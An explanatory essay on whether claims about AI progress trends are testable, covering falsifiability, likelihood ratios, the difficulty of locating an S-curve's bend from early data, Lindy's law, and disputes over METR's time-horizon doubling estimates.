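# Unfalsifiable Trend Stories About AI Progress and How to Make Them Testable

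## What makes a claim about a trend testable

Arguments about where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading usually rest on a trend story, which is a claim about the shape of progress that people use to explain past data and anticipate future data. Popular versions hold that progress is exponential, that it is flattening out, or that it is still early. A trend story is falsifiable if it rules out some observation that somebody could make by a stated time. Many trend stories, as people usually tell them, rule out nothing. This problem is older than AI, and philosophers of science worked out most of its forms during the twentieth century.

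Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period of time. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current rate; for something that grows by a factor of *g* each year, it is ln 2 / ln *g* years. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six), which is a doubling about every five months. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation METR, proposed measuring what AI systems can do by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a given probability. They found that the time horizon at 50% reliability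 had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### GPT-5 as evidence for both sides

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people had expected to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* (2025), called it "just the latest incremental advance" and took it as proof that the field had hit a wall. He noted that OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of the month fell from 75% to 14% within an hour on the betting site Polymarket. Two weeks after the launch, the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, similarly judged GPT-5 marginally better in some uses and worse in others.

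Others saw no slowdown that same summer. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) said that autonomous capabilities might recently have advanced even faster than the long-term trend. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025; AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across the board) described progress on software tasks as on trend or somewhat above it. It treated this as evidence against the idea that AI had reached the top of its S-curve, where early exponential growth levels off, shortly after GPT-4.

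The same data can support a claim of slowdown or acceleration, without any arithmetical mistake, depending on whether progress is expressed as percentage gains or doubling times. METR put the 50% time horizon of GPT-3 at nine seconds, of GPT-4 at five minutes and of GPT-5 at two hours and seventeen minutes. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, Obsolete's reply to the slowdown story, presents these figures as a 3,230% gain followed by a 2,640% gain, and concedes a relative slowdown. But the first gain took 34 months and the second took 29, so the doubling time fell from about 6.7 months to about 6.1, a slight speed-up.

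Marcus had been predicting a letdown for some time before GPT-5 was released. METR had published its seven-month doubling time in March, and GPT-5 could have fallen far below that trend line. Marcus's prediction was harder to test because "underwhelming" doesn't specify a level of performance. GPT-5's horizon of two hours and seventeen minutes was underwhelming to people who expected AGI, but it would have astonished nearly anyone in 2022.

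### Claims with no deadline

Karl Popper based *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) on an asymmetry between universal and existential statements. "Growth never slows" is universal because it covers every year, so one slow year refutes it, but no run of fast years can prove it. "Growth will eventually slow" is existential because it means that growth will fall below today's rate in some unspecified year. One slow year proves it, but no finite record can refute it, since growth could still slow after the record ends.

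"Growth will eventually slow" is almost certainly true, because chips, electricity and money are finite. That makes it safe to say in an argument, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to expect a slowdown next year or in 2060. Adding a level and a date makes it testable. "Over the calendar year 2027, METR's 50% time horizon will take more than twelve months to double" could turn out wrong by January 2028, provided that someone also specifies how to measure it. The optimist's "scaling will get there in the end" has the same logical form and needs the same additions.

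In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a testable and an untestable version of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version is that a model's prediction error on data it has not seen falls along a power-law curve as training compute rises. If the error stops falling, the hypothesis is false. The strong version adds that new cognitive abilities appear sharply and unpredictably as the error drops. Because it holds that these abilities are unpredictable, it cannot predict which ability should appear at which scale, only that ever larger models may lead to new ones. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin judge the weak version testable but uninteresting on its own, since people care about error rates only because they expect abilities to follow.

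By Popper's standard, Marcus's central claim that "Pure scaling simply isn't the path to AGI" is more testable than many of its critics allow. It is a universal negative, so one AGI built by pure scaling would refute it. A possible counterexample came in September 2026, when OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that the model looked like a genuine advance, denied that its results proved AGI, and found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that the system worked by building symbolic models of its surroundings. The counterexample could therefore fail because the system wasn't AGI or because it wasn't built by pure scaling, and the claim's logical form doesn't settle what "AGI" or "pure" covers.

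### Choosing what to blame

A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, which are further claims about the instruments, the conditions or the case at hand. The physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine generalised it in 1951. If hypothesis H and assumption A together imply observation E, and E fails to appear, then H and A are not both true, but logic alone doesn't show which to reject. So Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are a little too quick to call the weak scaling hypothesis easy to falsify. A lab whose error curve went flat could blame bad data or a bug in the training run before it blamed the power law.

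People who treated GPT-5 as a test of the hypothesis that more training compute makes better models were assuming that it had received a lot more compute. That assumption was probably wrong, though it was natural, because OpenAI had historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation. Soon after launch the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, that people were wrongly judging GPT-5 as a scale-up in compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gave the argument in detail. Most of the cost of a language model had been in pre-training, where it learns to predict text, with about a hundredth as much spent on post-training, which shapes its behaviour. From about September 2024, new post-training methods let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's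 illustration, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of post-training could match what had taken $200 million plus $2 million. OpenAI, short of time and under pressure from competitors, applied the new methods to a smaller model.

If that is right, GPT-5 provides little evidence about what a hundredfold increase in compute would do, and Marcus's inference from GPT-5 to the failure of scaling loses its main support. But sceptics have a decent reply, based on material from Epoch AI itself. GPT-4.5, the bigger model from early 2025, was probably also an attempt to build a model worthy of the name GPT-5. A sceptic can say that GPT-4.5 was the test of scale, and that OpenAI gave it the smaller number because it fell short. The argument is then about a different model, and depends on different assumptions about how much compute went into it and how much improvement anyone should have expected.

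### Repairs that make new predictions

When a prediction fails, scientists often blame auxiliary assumptions, and they are often right, so banning the practice would rule out good theories along with bad ones. In 1970, Imre Lakatos proposed judging changes to those assumptions by what they lead to. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters protect and a surrounding belt of assumptions that they are willing to adjust. The programme is progressive when the adjustments yield new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating when each adjustment only absorbs the latest failure.

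Epoch AI's repair did yield a new prediction. Post-training compute was growing so fast (tenfold every four months, by one estimate) that it would soon stop being a small part of the budget, and further gains would then again require larger training runs overall. Epoch AI therefore wrote in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also listed what could make this wrong, including a shortage of good training data. The forecast was right. According to Axios, OpenAI said a year later that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 specialised chips in Texas.

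But the forecast was about what OpenAI would spend, and its success does not show that the spending made the model better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits bets on pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful outputs) and alignment research together. People can also quote the size of the improvement selectively. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record 166 on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering alone Astra trails, 164 to 167.

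Marcus's programme is harder to judge because so much has come to count as "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The GPT-5 post ended with a plea for this approach and said that only systems able to reason over lasting representations of the world would have a real chance of reaching AGI. A year later a leading system was building symbolic world models, which looks like a successful prediction, and Marcus had been urging the approach for much longer than a year. But in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus also credited the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to a 3,167-line piece of conventional code at its centre: "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." By that post's reckoning, any system that calls on computer code relies partly on symbolic AI. Nearly every serious AI product now does that, so there are hardly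 any "pure" systems left whose success could count against the theory.

Above-trend progress is also hard to explain by scale if training compute stayed on trend. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made an unusually large jump in 2026, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected that larger or better pre-training was a substantial part of the reason, and guessed that the training compute was around 10²⁷ operations. But Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that the long-run trend would give about that much compute anyway. Pre-training is therefore an awkward explanation for the jump unless most of its effect came from better methods or data rather than greater scale.

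One way to test such a claim is to hold the model fixed and change the software around it. The ARC Prize organisation, in a post that Marcus reproduces, reported that Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments, and 99% with a different harness, the program that passes information to and from the model. The surrounding software therefore matters a great deal. But Astra, a neural network trained at record scale, wrote the symbolic notes that impressed Marcus, so believers in scaling can also cite them as evidence for their view.

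### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argued in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, one it would very probably have failed if it were false.

Marcus observed that users were posting GPT-5's ridiculous errors within hours, and wrote that a week without a flood of them would have been genuinely impressive. He did therefore name an observation that would have counted against stalling. But the test is weak, because a flood of errors was nearly certain whether or not progress had stalled. With so many people hunting for mistakes, a far better model than GPT-5 would probably have produced a flood too.

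Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6 is a somewhat better test, because OpenAI could have kept getting more out of smaller models. But the company was filling new data centres with chips, so a larger training run was likely even if Epoch AI had misunderstood why GPT-5 was small.

Redwood Research's use of the time-horizon trend is the most severe of these tests, but only for the claim that AI levelled off soon after GPT-4, which had a five-minute horizon. If that claim were true, a model that could do two-hour tasks in 2025 would have been very surprising. The same result doesn't test the claim that AI will level off in 2028.

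### What a likelihood ratio adds

Popper's scheme doesn't fit probabilistic forecasts well. If someone gives a slowdown a 10% chance and it happens, their forecast has not been strictly refuted. Probability theory handles this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the prior odds between the hypotheses by this ratio gives the new odds.

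Two people tell different stories about a trend over the coming year. The first says that anything could happen and gives equal probability to the trend speeding up, holding and slowing down. The second gives those outcomes probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%. Suppose a listener starts out with no preference between the two stories.

| What happens | First story | Second story | Likelihood ratio, second to first | Listener's probability for the second story afterwards |
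|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend speeds up | 33% | 20% | 0.6 | 38% |
| Trend holds | 33% | 70% | 2.1 | 68% |
| Trend slows | 33% | 10% | 0.3 | 23% |

The second story's odds relative to the first are multiplied by 2.1 if the trend holds and by 0.3 if it slows. The average of the three ratios, weighted by the first story's probabilities, is exactly 1. This is true in general because multiplying each ratio by the probability in its denominator leaves the second story's probability for that outcome, and those probabilities sum to 1. A story can therefore gain support from one outcome (a ratio above 1) only if it would lose support from another (a ratio below 1).

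People who say that every outcome is "consistent with" their story are in effect giving each outcome a probability near 100%, but the probabilities of a year's three possible outcomes must add up to 100%. If they had to divide 100% among the three, their forecast would be close to the first column. It could still beat a bolder forecast that missed, but not one that was right. If the trend holds for three years in a row and both forecasts stay the same, the odds move about nine to one in favour of the bolder story, and after a slow fourth year they would still favour it by nearly three to one.

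The same arithmetic limits how much a believer in scaling can blame the auxiliary assumption that GPT-5 was a big scale-up. In an example with invented numbers, the believer was 90% sure of that assumption before the launch. A disappointing model had a 10% chance if scaling works and GPT-5 was a scale-up, and a 60% chance otherwise. If scaling works, the overall chance of disappointment was 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 15%, against 60% if it does not. A disappointing GPT-5 therefore cuts the odds on scaling to a quarter of what they were. Even with no new information about compute, it also raises the probability that GPT-5 was not a scale-up, from 10% to 40% for somebody certain that scaling works and from 10% to 25% for somebody who had given scaling an 80% chance. Some of the blame therefore belongs to the assumption, but to put all of it there, the believer needs separate evidence that GPT-5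 was not a scale-up, of the kind that Epoch AI collected. Given that evidence, disappointment was 60% likely whether or not scaling works, so the likelihood ratio returns to 1 and GPT-5 is not evidence for or against scaling.

### False, empty and untested

Critics of a trend story often fail to distinguish between the complaints that it is false, that it is true but uninformative, and that nobody has tested it yet, though each calls for a different response.

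In March 2025, Benjamin Todd published figures for what a continuation of current trends would mean for AI capabilities by the end of 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked those figures in October and found them too slow. The claim was false, but readers can use the error because they know its direction, which is that the trend Todd drew was not steep enough.

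No evidence could count against claims like "growth will eventually slow" or "larger models may lead to new abilities", so they need to be more specific to be testable. For the strong scaling hypothesis, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want researchers to predict, before scaling up a model, exactly which abilities will emerge. They also want researchers to pre-register the prediction, which means publishing it and the method of judging it before anyone knows the result.

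Todd's March 2025 article also claimed that four drivers of progress (pre-training, reinforcement learning, extra computation at the time of answering, and the software that turns models into agents) would all keep working through 2028. Todd reports that they have so far, but the deadline is still two years away. The claim is falsifiable but can't yet be counted as a success, and it would be easier to test if it specified how much progress counts as "keep working".

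Marcus's case against scaling treats a claim as false when it is more accurate to call it untestable. Marcus writes that the idea that scaling alone might lead to AGI is a hypothesis, and that after half a trillion dollars it is obviously time to move on. But supporters who say only that scaling might work, without giving a date or a budget, have made a claim that is compatible with any amount of spending and any number of disappointing models. Marcus could test the claim if they said how much compute it would take, by what year, and which tasks the resulting system could then do.

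## The S-curve story and why early data cannot locate the bend

A common reply to charts of fast AI progress is that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Sigmoid is another word for an S-curve. The curve bends at its inflection point, where growth per unit of time stops rising, and the level it approaches is its ceiling. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. AI progress has been roughly exponential so far.
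2. Exponential growth uses up finite resources.
3. So growth will slow at some point and level off.
4. So AI will level off before it reaches the level that people are worried (or excited) about.

Steps 1 to 3 are more or less right, though finite resources imply only that growth must stop, and it could also stop abruptly or reverse. Step 4 doesn't follow, because it needs a value for the ceiling, and the earlier steps hold whether the ceiling is twice today's level or a million times higher. They don't give a date for the bend either. Scott Alexander made this complaint in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He grants that the slogan is technically true, then lists forecasters who expected a bend much too soon.

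Fitting an S-curve to the progress so far usually fails to locate the ceiling or the date of the bend. The reasons are easiest to see in the algebra.

### The gap between a logistic curve and an exponential

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve:

y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here y is the quantity at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, where y is half of K. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the curve is close to the pure exponential E = K exp(r(t − t₀)). In terms of E, the logistic curve is y = E / (1 + E/K). The fraction by which it falls short of the exponential is therefore

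1 − y/E = (E/K) / (1 + E/K) = y/K

So the shortfall equals the share of the ceiling that the quantity has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the logistic curve is only 10% below the exponential, a gap that measurement error can easily hide. In practice the gap is even harder to see, because nobody knows the matching exponential in advance. An exponential fitted to the data will grow slightly more slowly than the matching one, which hides part of the shortfall.

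The time left until the inflection is ln(K/y − 1) / r. For a capability with an initial doubling time of four months, here is how things stand under three different ceilings:

| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's level | Shortfall from the exponential today | Doubling time today | Time until the inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 100 | 1% | 4.04 months | 27 months |
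| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.004 months | 40 months |

No real measurement of AI progress could distinguish a doubling time of 4.04 months from one of 4.004, so a sceptic can't show from the data that the ceiling is near. A clean exponential should give an optimist little reassurance either, because the data would still look like one a little over a year before the inflection. Even if the ceiling were a thousand times higher than today's level, the inflection would come within three and a half years.

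Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic axis, on which an exponential is a straight line. A logistic curve on such an axis has a slope of r(1 − y/K), which falls throughout, so the curve bends downwards even before the inflection at t₀. Only on an ordinary axis does it switch there from bending upwards to bending downwards. On the logarithmic axis, the slope at t₀ has dropped to half its initial value, which in this example means that the doubling time has gone from four months to eight. A line that still looks straight is good evidence that the inflection hasn't happened yet, but weak evidence of when it will.

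### What happens when people fit the curve anyway

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, trace the difficulty of locating the bend to what they call the damping term. They write growth as y′ = r · H(y) · y, where H is the damping term, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For a logistic curve with ceiling K, H is the straight line 1 − y/K. We can estimate r from early data, but H is close to 1 at that stage whatever the ceiling is.

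H also doesn't have to be a straight line. In one of their examples, H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, and only then starts to fall. Growth up to that point is purely exponential, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from this phase would fit a ceiling of 1, 2 or 5 equally well. Statisticians call a parameter like this unidentifiable, because different values of it would produce the same data.

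This can happen in fairly realistic cases. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population split into a small group (10%) and a large one (90%). In one epidemic, 80% of the large group was immune. In the other, nobody in the large group was immune, but its members took ten days to become infectious instead of one. With suitable immunity levels in the small group, the case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply. Anyone forecasting on day 18 from the case counts alone should have made the same forecast for both epidemics.

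Assuming that a trend is logistic builds a ceiling into the forecast. Three perfect data points would be enough to fix the curve's three parameters, but real data points aren't perfect. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, the mathematician John D. Cook tested the most favourable case, in which the forecaster knows for certain that the curve is logistic. Cook drew 16 points from a curve with a ceiling of 1, added some noise and had standard software estimate the ceiling. The software failed to find an answer when the points went up to about 12% of the ceiling, and also when they went up to the inflection. With points up to 88% of the ceiling, it gave estimates between 0.83 and 1.70, and with points up to 95%, the estimates were between 0.90 and 1.18.

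Cook's test is a bit harsh because the noise was the same size everywhere, which made it larger than most of the true values at the early end. But even with 10,000 early points, a commenter on the post who recovered the growth rate well still could not estimate the ceiling well.

The errors also tend to go in one direction. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to a simulated epidemic as it unfolded, the estimated inflection stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real inflection arrived. Early estimates of the ceiling also tend towards twice the current level. So someone who fits an S-curve to an exponential trend will often conclude that the bend is happening about now, no matter when they fit it.

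In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), the forecaster Theodore Modis reports the same bias after 22 years and at least 15,000 fits. To compensate, Modis usually makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Modis still defends the method when the data cover enough of the curve. If they cover about half, with errors of about 10% on each point, the estimated ceiling should be within 20% of the true one, at 95% confidence. A forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates turned out 18% too low after ten years, which Modis put down to bad luck. That explanation is fair because the error was within the method's expected range.

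Another part of Modis's defence is harder to test. The forecasts hold only under "natural circumstances", meaning kinds of event that already occurred in the period the data cover. New products from competitors usually qualify, but a nuclear war does not. Modis also allows that a company might change enough to become a different "species" with a different curve. These conditions are sensible, but a forecaster can use them to excuse almost any miss unless somebody decides beforehand what counts as a new kind of event or a new species.

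### Birth rates and solar power

Alexander's main example of predicting a bend too early is a sigmoid that a Wharton team fitted to METR's time horizons. His other two examples, birth rates and solar power, have longer records, and both have changed direction recently.

Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024) compares United Nations fertility projections with what happened. South Korea went from 1.22 children per woman in 2010 to 0.91 in 2019, while successive UN projections showed a recovery beginning almost at once. Finland followed a similar pattern, falling from 1.86 to 1.36. The post covers these countries because their birth rates had fallen the most, so the forecasts were bound to look too high. But fertility also fell faster than the UN expected in India, China and the United States, which were included for their size. A commenter who had studied the countries where most future births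 will occur found that fertility in most of them had declined less than projected. Overall, the UN's projections were too high, but not by much. According to Telangana Today's *Global population to touch 10.3 billion by 2080, projects UN*, the UN's 2024 estimate of the world's population in 2100 was 6% lower than its estimate a decade earlier.

South Korea's statistical office then made the opposite mistake. It had forecast that fertility would reach a low of 0.7 in 2024 and then recover. In December 2023, it replaced this with a forecast of a further fall to 0.65 in 2025, as The Japan Times (2023) reported. Births instead rose year on year in every month from July 2024 through September 2026, when the fertility rate reached 0.95, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026). Marriages are now falling again, so the recovery may not last.

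Solar power is the better example for Alexander. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes an annual World Energy Outlook, and the researcher Auke Hoekstra has charted its solar projections against actual installations. The energy analyst Jonathan Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that annual installations grew rapidly, while each year the IEA raised its starting point and again projected flat installations. Around 2018 it projected roughly 100 gigawatts (GW) a year. The world installed 634 GW in 2025, by the IEA's own count.

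The IEA's flat lines were scenarios that assumed roughly constant policy, not outright forecasts, but Koomey doesn't think that excuses them. The cost of solar panels had dropped by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production, so two decades of flat installations would have made panels much cheaper, which should have increased demand. A study of every IEA Outlook from 1993 to 2022, summarised by pv magazine, found that they were largely accurate on total energy demand but badly underestimated solar.

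However, Alexander's claim that the amount of solar deployed grows "at the same rate" every year was already wrong in May 2026. Growth in annual installations had slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026), which uses a slightly higher count than the IEA's. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects installations to fall 14% to 547 GW in 2026, the first fall in more than a decade. The main cause is new rules in China that force solar producers to sell their power on the open market at much lower prices.

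The IEA's 2025 Outlook had again shown roughly flat installations, averaging 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035, as TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reported. This time the flat line looks about right, but the agency deserves little credit, since anyone who predicts every year that growth is about to stop will eventually be correct. The research firm BloombergNEF deserves more, because it forecast in December 2025 that installations would fall in 2026 for the first time in records going back to 2000. It cited policy changes and saturated markets, according to Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025). BloombergNEF got the direction right but underestimated the fall, and has since cut its 2026 forecast from 649 GW to 556 GW.

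It still isn't clear whether solar has passed its inflection point. Øvrebø reports that the IEA expects installations to recover to 632 GW a year by 2030. The world's total capacity passed 3,000 GW in early 2026, so a logistic curve with its inflection at that level would have a ceiling of about 6,000 GW. The IEA's forecast would bring the total close to 6,000 GW by the end of 2030, with the world still adding more than 600 GW a year. If that happens, solar's growth curve will have bent without being logistic.

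### Stacked S-curves

Some trends flatten and stay flat. The airspeed record climbed for decades as jets replaced propellers, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, the record the SR-71, an American spy plane, set in 1976. Astral Codex Ten describes this as three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it, and says that eventually nobody had enough reason to pay for the next. The plateau would be higher if rocket planes counted, since the X-15 had already flown at more than 7,000 km/h in 1967.

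A series of S-curves can look like a single exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. Modis calls them cascading S-curves and notes that a large S-curve can consist of smaller ones. For example, the clock speeds of computer chips stopped climbing in the mid-2000s, but operations per second kept growing because manufacturers put more processor cores on each chip. Similarly, American oil production peaked around 1970, as the geologist M. King Hubbert had predicted in 1956, but shale drilling took it past that peak in the late 2010s. Hubbert also expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, but as Sandberg and colleagues point out, it kept rising.

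Stacked curves are therefore a real pattern, but they make the S-curve story very hard to refute. If AI keeps improving, a believer in S-curves can say that pre-training levelled off and reinforcement learning started a new curve. If AI slows down, the believer can say the old curve has reached its ceiling. An optimist can use the same picture to explain away any slowdown as a gap between curves. The story is testable only if whoever tells it says in advance where one curve ends and the next begins, because otherwise they can draw the boundary after seeing the result. For example, "pre-training is levelling off" is testable if it means that a larger pre-training run, with the post-training methods held fixed, will yield less than some stated improvement.

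### Lindy's law as a default

For people who don't understand the process behind a trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law: on average, a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The reasoning is that somebody who comes across a process at a random moment is equally likely to be at any point in its life. Let f be the fraction of its life that has passed. If the process is *a* years old, its total life is *a*/f, and the probability that this exceeds T years is the probability that f is less than *a*/T, which is simply *a*/T. This is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. The probability that the trend ends within the next s years is then

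1 − a / (a + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. Other start dates are just as defensible:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years, exponent 1 | Same, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks took over image recognition | 14 years | 12.5% | 23% |
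| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

The last column is there because "on average" could refer to the median or the mean. With exponent 1, the median remaining life equals the trend's current age, but the mean is infinite. The mean equals the current age only when the exponent is 2, which raises Alexander's 22% to 40%. Alexander admits not knowing what a Pareto distribution means for AI.

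It is also unclear what counts as the end of a trend. Alexander applies the law to the time before a trend "changes shape", which would include speeding up. If AI progress did accelerate around 2024, as METR suspected, the current trend is only about two years old.

A deeper objection is that people don't come across AI at a random moment in its history. They ask how long the trend will last because it has become large, expensive and alarming, which is also when it might be running into limits. Sandberg and colleagues add that reasoning about a trend's age doesn't carry over to its level. An S-curve spends most of its time near zero or near its ceiling, so it is unlikely to be halfway up at a random moment. They accept that the principle can apply to the date of the inflection if the starting date is known, but advise caution.

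Lindy's law also implies that a trend becomes less likely to end in any given year as it ages, whereas growth that uses up a finite resource becomes more likely to end. At the end of 2025, annual solar installations had not fallen for 25 years, so Lindy's law with exponent 1 gave a 1 − 25/26, or about 4%, chance of a fall in 2026. BloombergNEF predicted a fall, based on Chinese policy and saturated markets. This is a single case, picked with hindsight, but it shows how quickly knowledge of the mechanism should override the Lindy estimate.

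Even so, Lindy's law is a reasonable place to start. It produces a number, which the slogan about sigmoids doesn't, and it avoids the tendency of fitted curves to put the bend in the present. It doesn't especially favour optimists either, since with Alexander's start date it gives even odds that the trend will have ended by 2033. Anyone who thinks a slowdown within two years is much more or less likely than 22% can say so and give reasons.

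### When the mechanism gives the ceiling

Epidemics are the standard example of a ceiling that people can calculate in advance. A disease can't infect more people than there are. If each case initially infects R₀ others, and people mix at random, new infections start to decline once a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, which is two-thirds when R₀ is 3. The final total is higher, because people already infected go on infecting others. Early in an epidemic, however, estimates of R₀ are poor, and people change their behaviour in response to the forecasts. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many.

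Even a rough estimate of the ceiling helps a lot, because the time until the inflection depends on the ceiling's logarithm. Doubling the ceiling, K, delays the inflection by only about one doubling time. If the doubling time is four months and the curve really is logistic, someone who knows the ceiling to within a factor of two can place the inflection to within about four months. No fit to early data comes close to that precision. Knowing the growth rate also helps. When Sandberg and colleagues estimated a ceiling whose true value was 1 from five noisy points before the inflection, the average estimate was 0.88 with the growth rate unknown and 1.04 with it known. Both estimates look somewhat more accurate than they should, because Sandberg and colleagues assumed from the start that the ceiling was between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value.

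AI has no obvious equivalent of a population size. A benchmark score can't go above 100%, but that is a limit of the test. Engineers and economists can estimate how many chips and how much electricity and money will be available in a given year, and from that the limits on training compute. To estimate a ceiling on what AI can do, a forecaster also has to know how much capability each unit of compute will produce. That rate can change quickly, as it did with the post-training methods behind GPT-5. So a sceptic who expects electricity shortages to stop AI progress by 2030 has to forecast the efficiency of training as well as the supply of power.

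## The dispute over METR's chart of AI task length

In February 2026, a team at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that the inflection point had already passed. Alexander cites this curve, the Wharton sigmoid, as an example of predicting a bend too early. METR had fitted an exponential to nearly the same measurements. Each time horizon is an estimate from a statistical model, so the dispute is about both the estimates and the curve fitted to them.

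### From tasks to a trend line

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method that starts with tasks a program can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks: 66 that take people about a minute or less, 157 from the HCAST collection, and 5 research-engineering problems of about eight hours each from the RE-Bench benchmark.

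METR first measures how long a task takes people by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt it as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the times, so one very slow attempt distorts it less than it would an ordinary average.) If nobody has produced a usable time, an expert estimates one. Because these professionals are new to the code they work on, METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

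Next, an AI model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to that model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of completing it. The fit determines h and β. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model has an 82% chance on a one-hour task and a 37% chance on a 30-hour task, and its 80% horizon is 71 minutes.

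This logistic curve is a function of task length rather than time, so it doesn't assume that AI progress will level off. METR uses dates only in the last step, when it plots ln h for each leading model against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

### Seven months, then four, then 3.6

In its March 2025 report, METR used this procedure to estimate a doubling time of seven months. The report also mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* points out that only six data points supported it.

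In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. The doubling times on the two suites were:

| Models included | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

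The top row is a weak test of the new suite because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. In the second row, the doubling time fell from 5.4 to 4.3 months, mainly because estimates dropped at the early end of the line and rose at the late end. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. So part of the apparent speed-up between the old and new figures came from the choice of tasks.

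Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next update in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the doubling time was now about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, citing The Information for both figures. METR had again changed the suite, this time adding much longer tasks.

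The doubling times of seven, 4.3 and 3.6 months cover different periods and different tasks, so their decline doesn't necessarily show steady acceleration. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2024 was already 109 days, or 3.6 months. The figures fit a single speed-up around 2024, followed by steady exponential growth, at least as well as they fit continuing acceleration.

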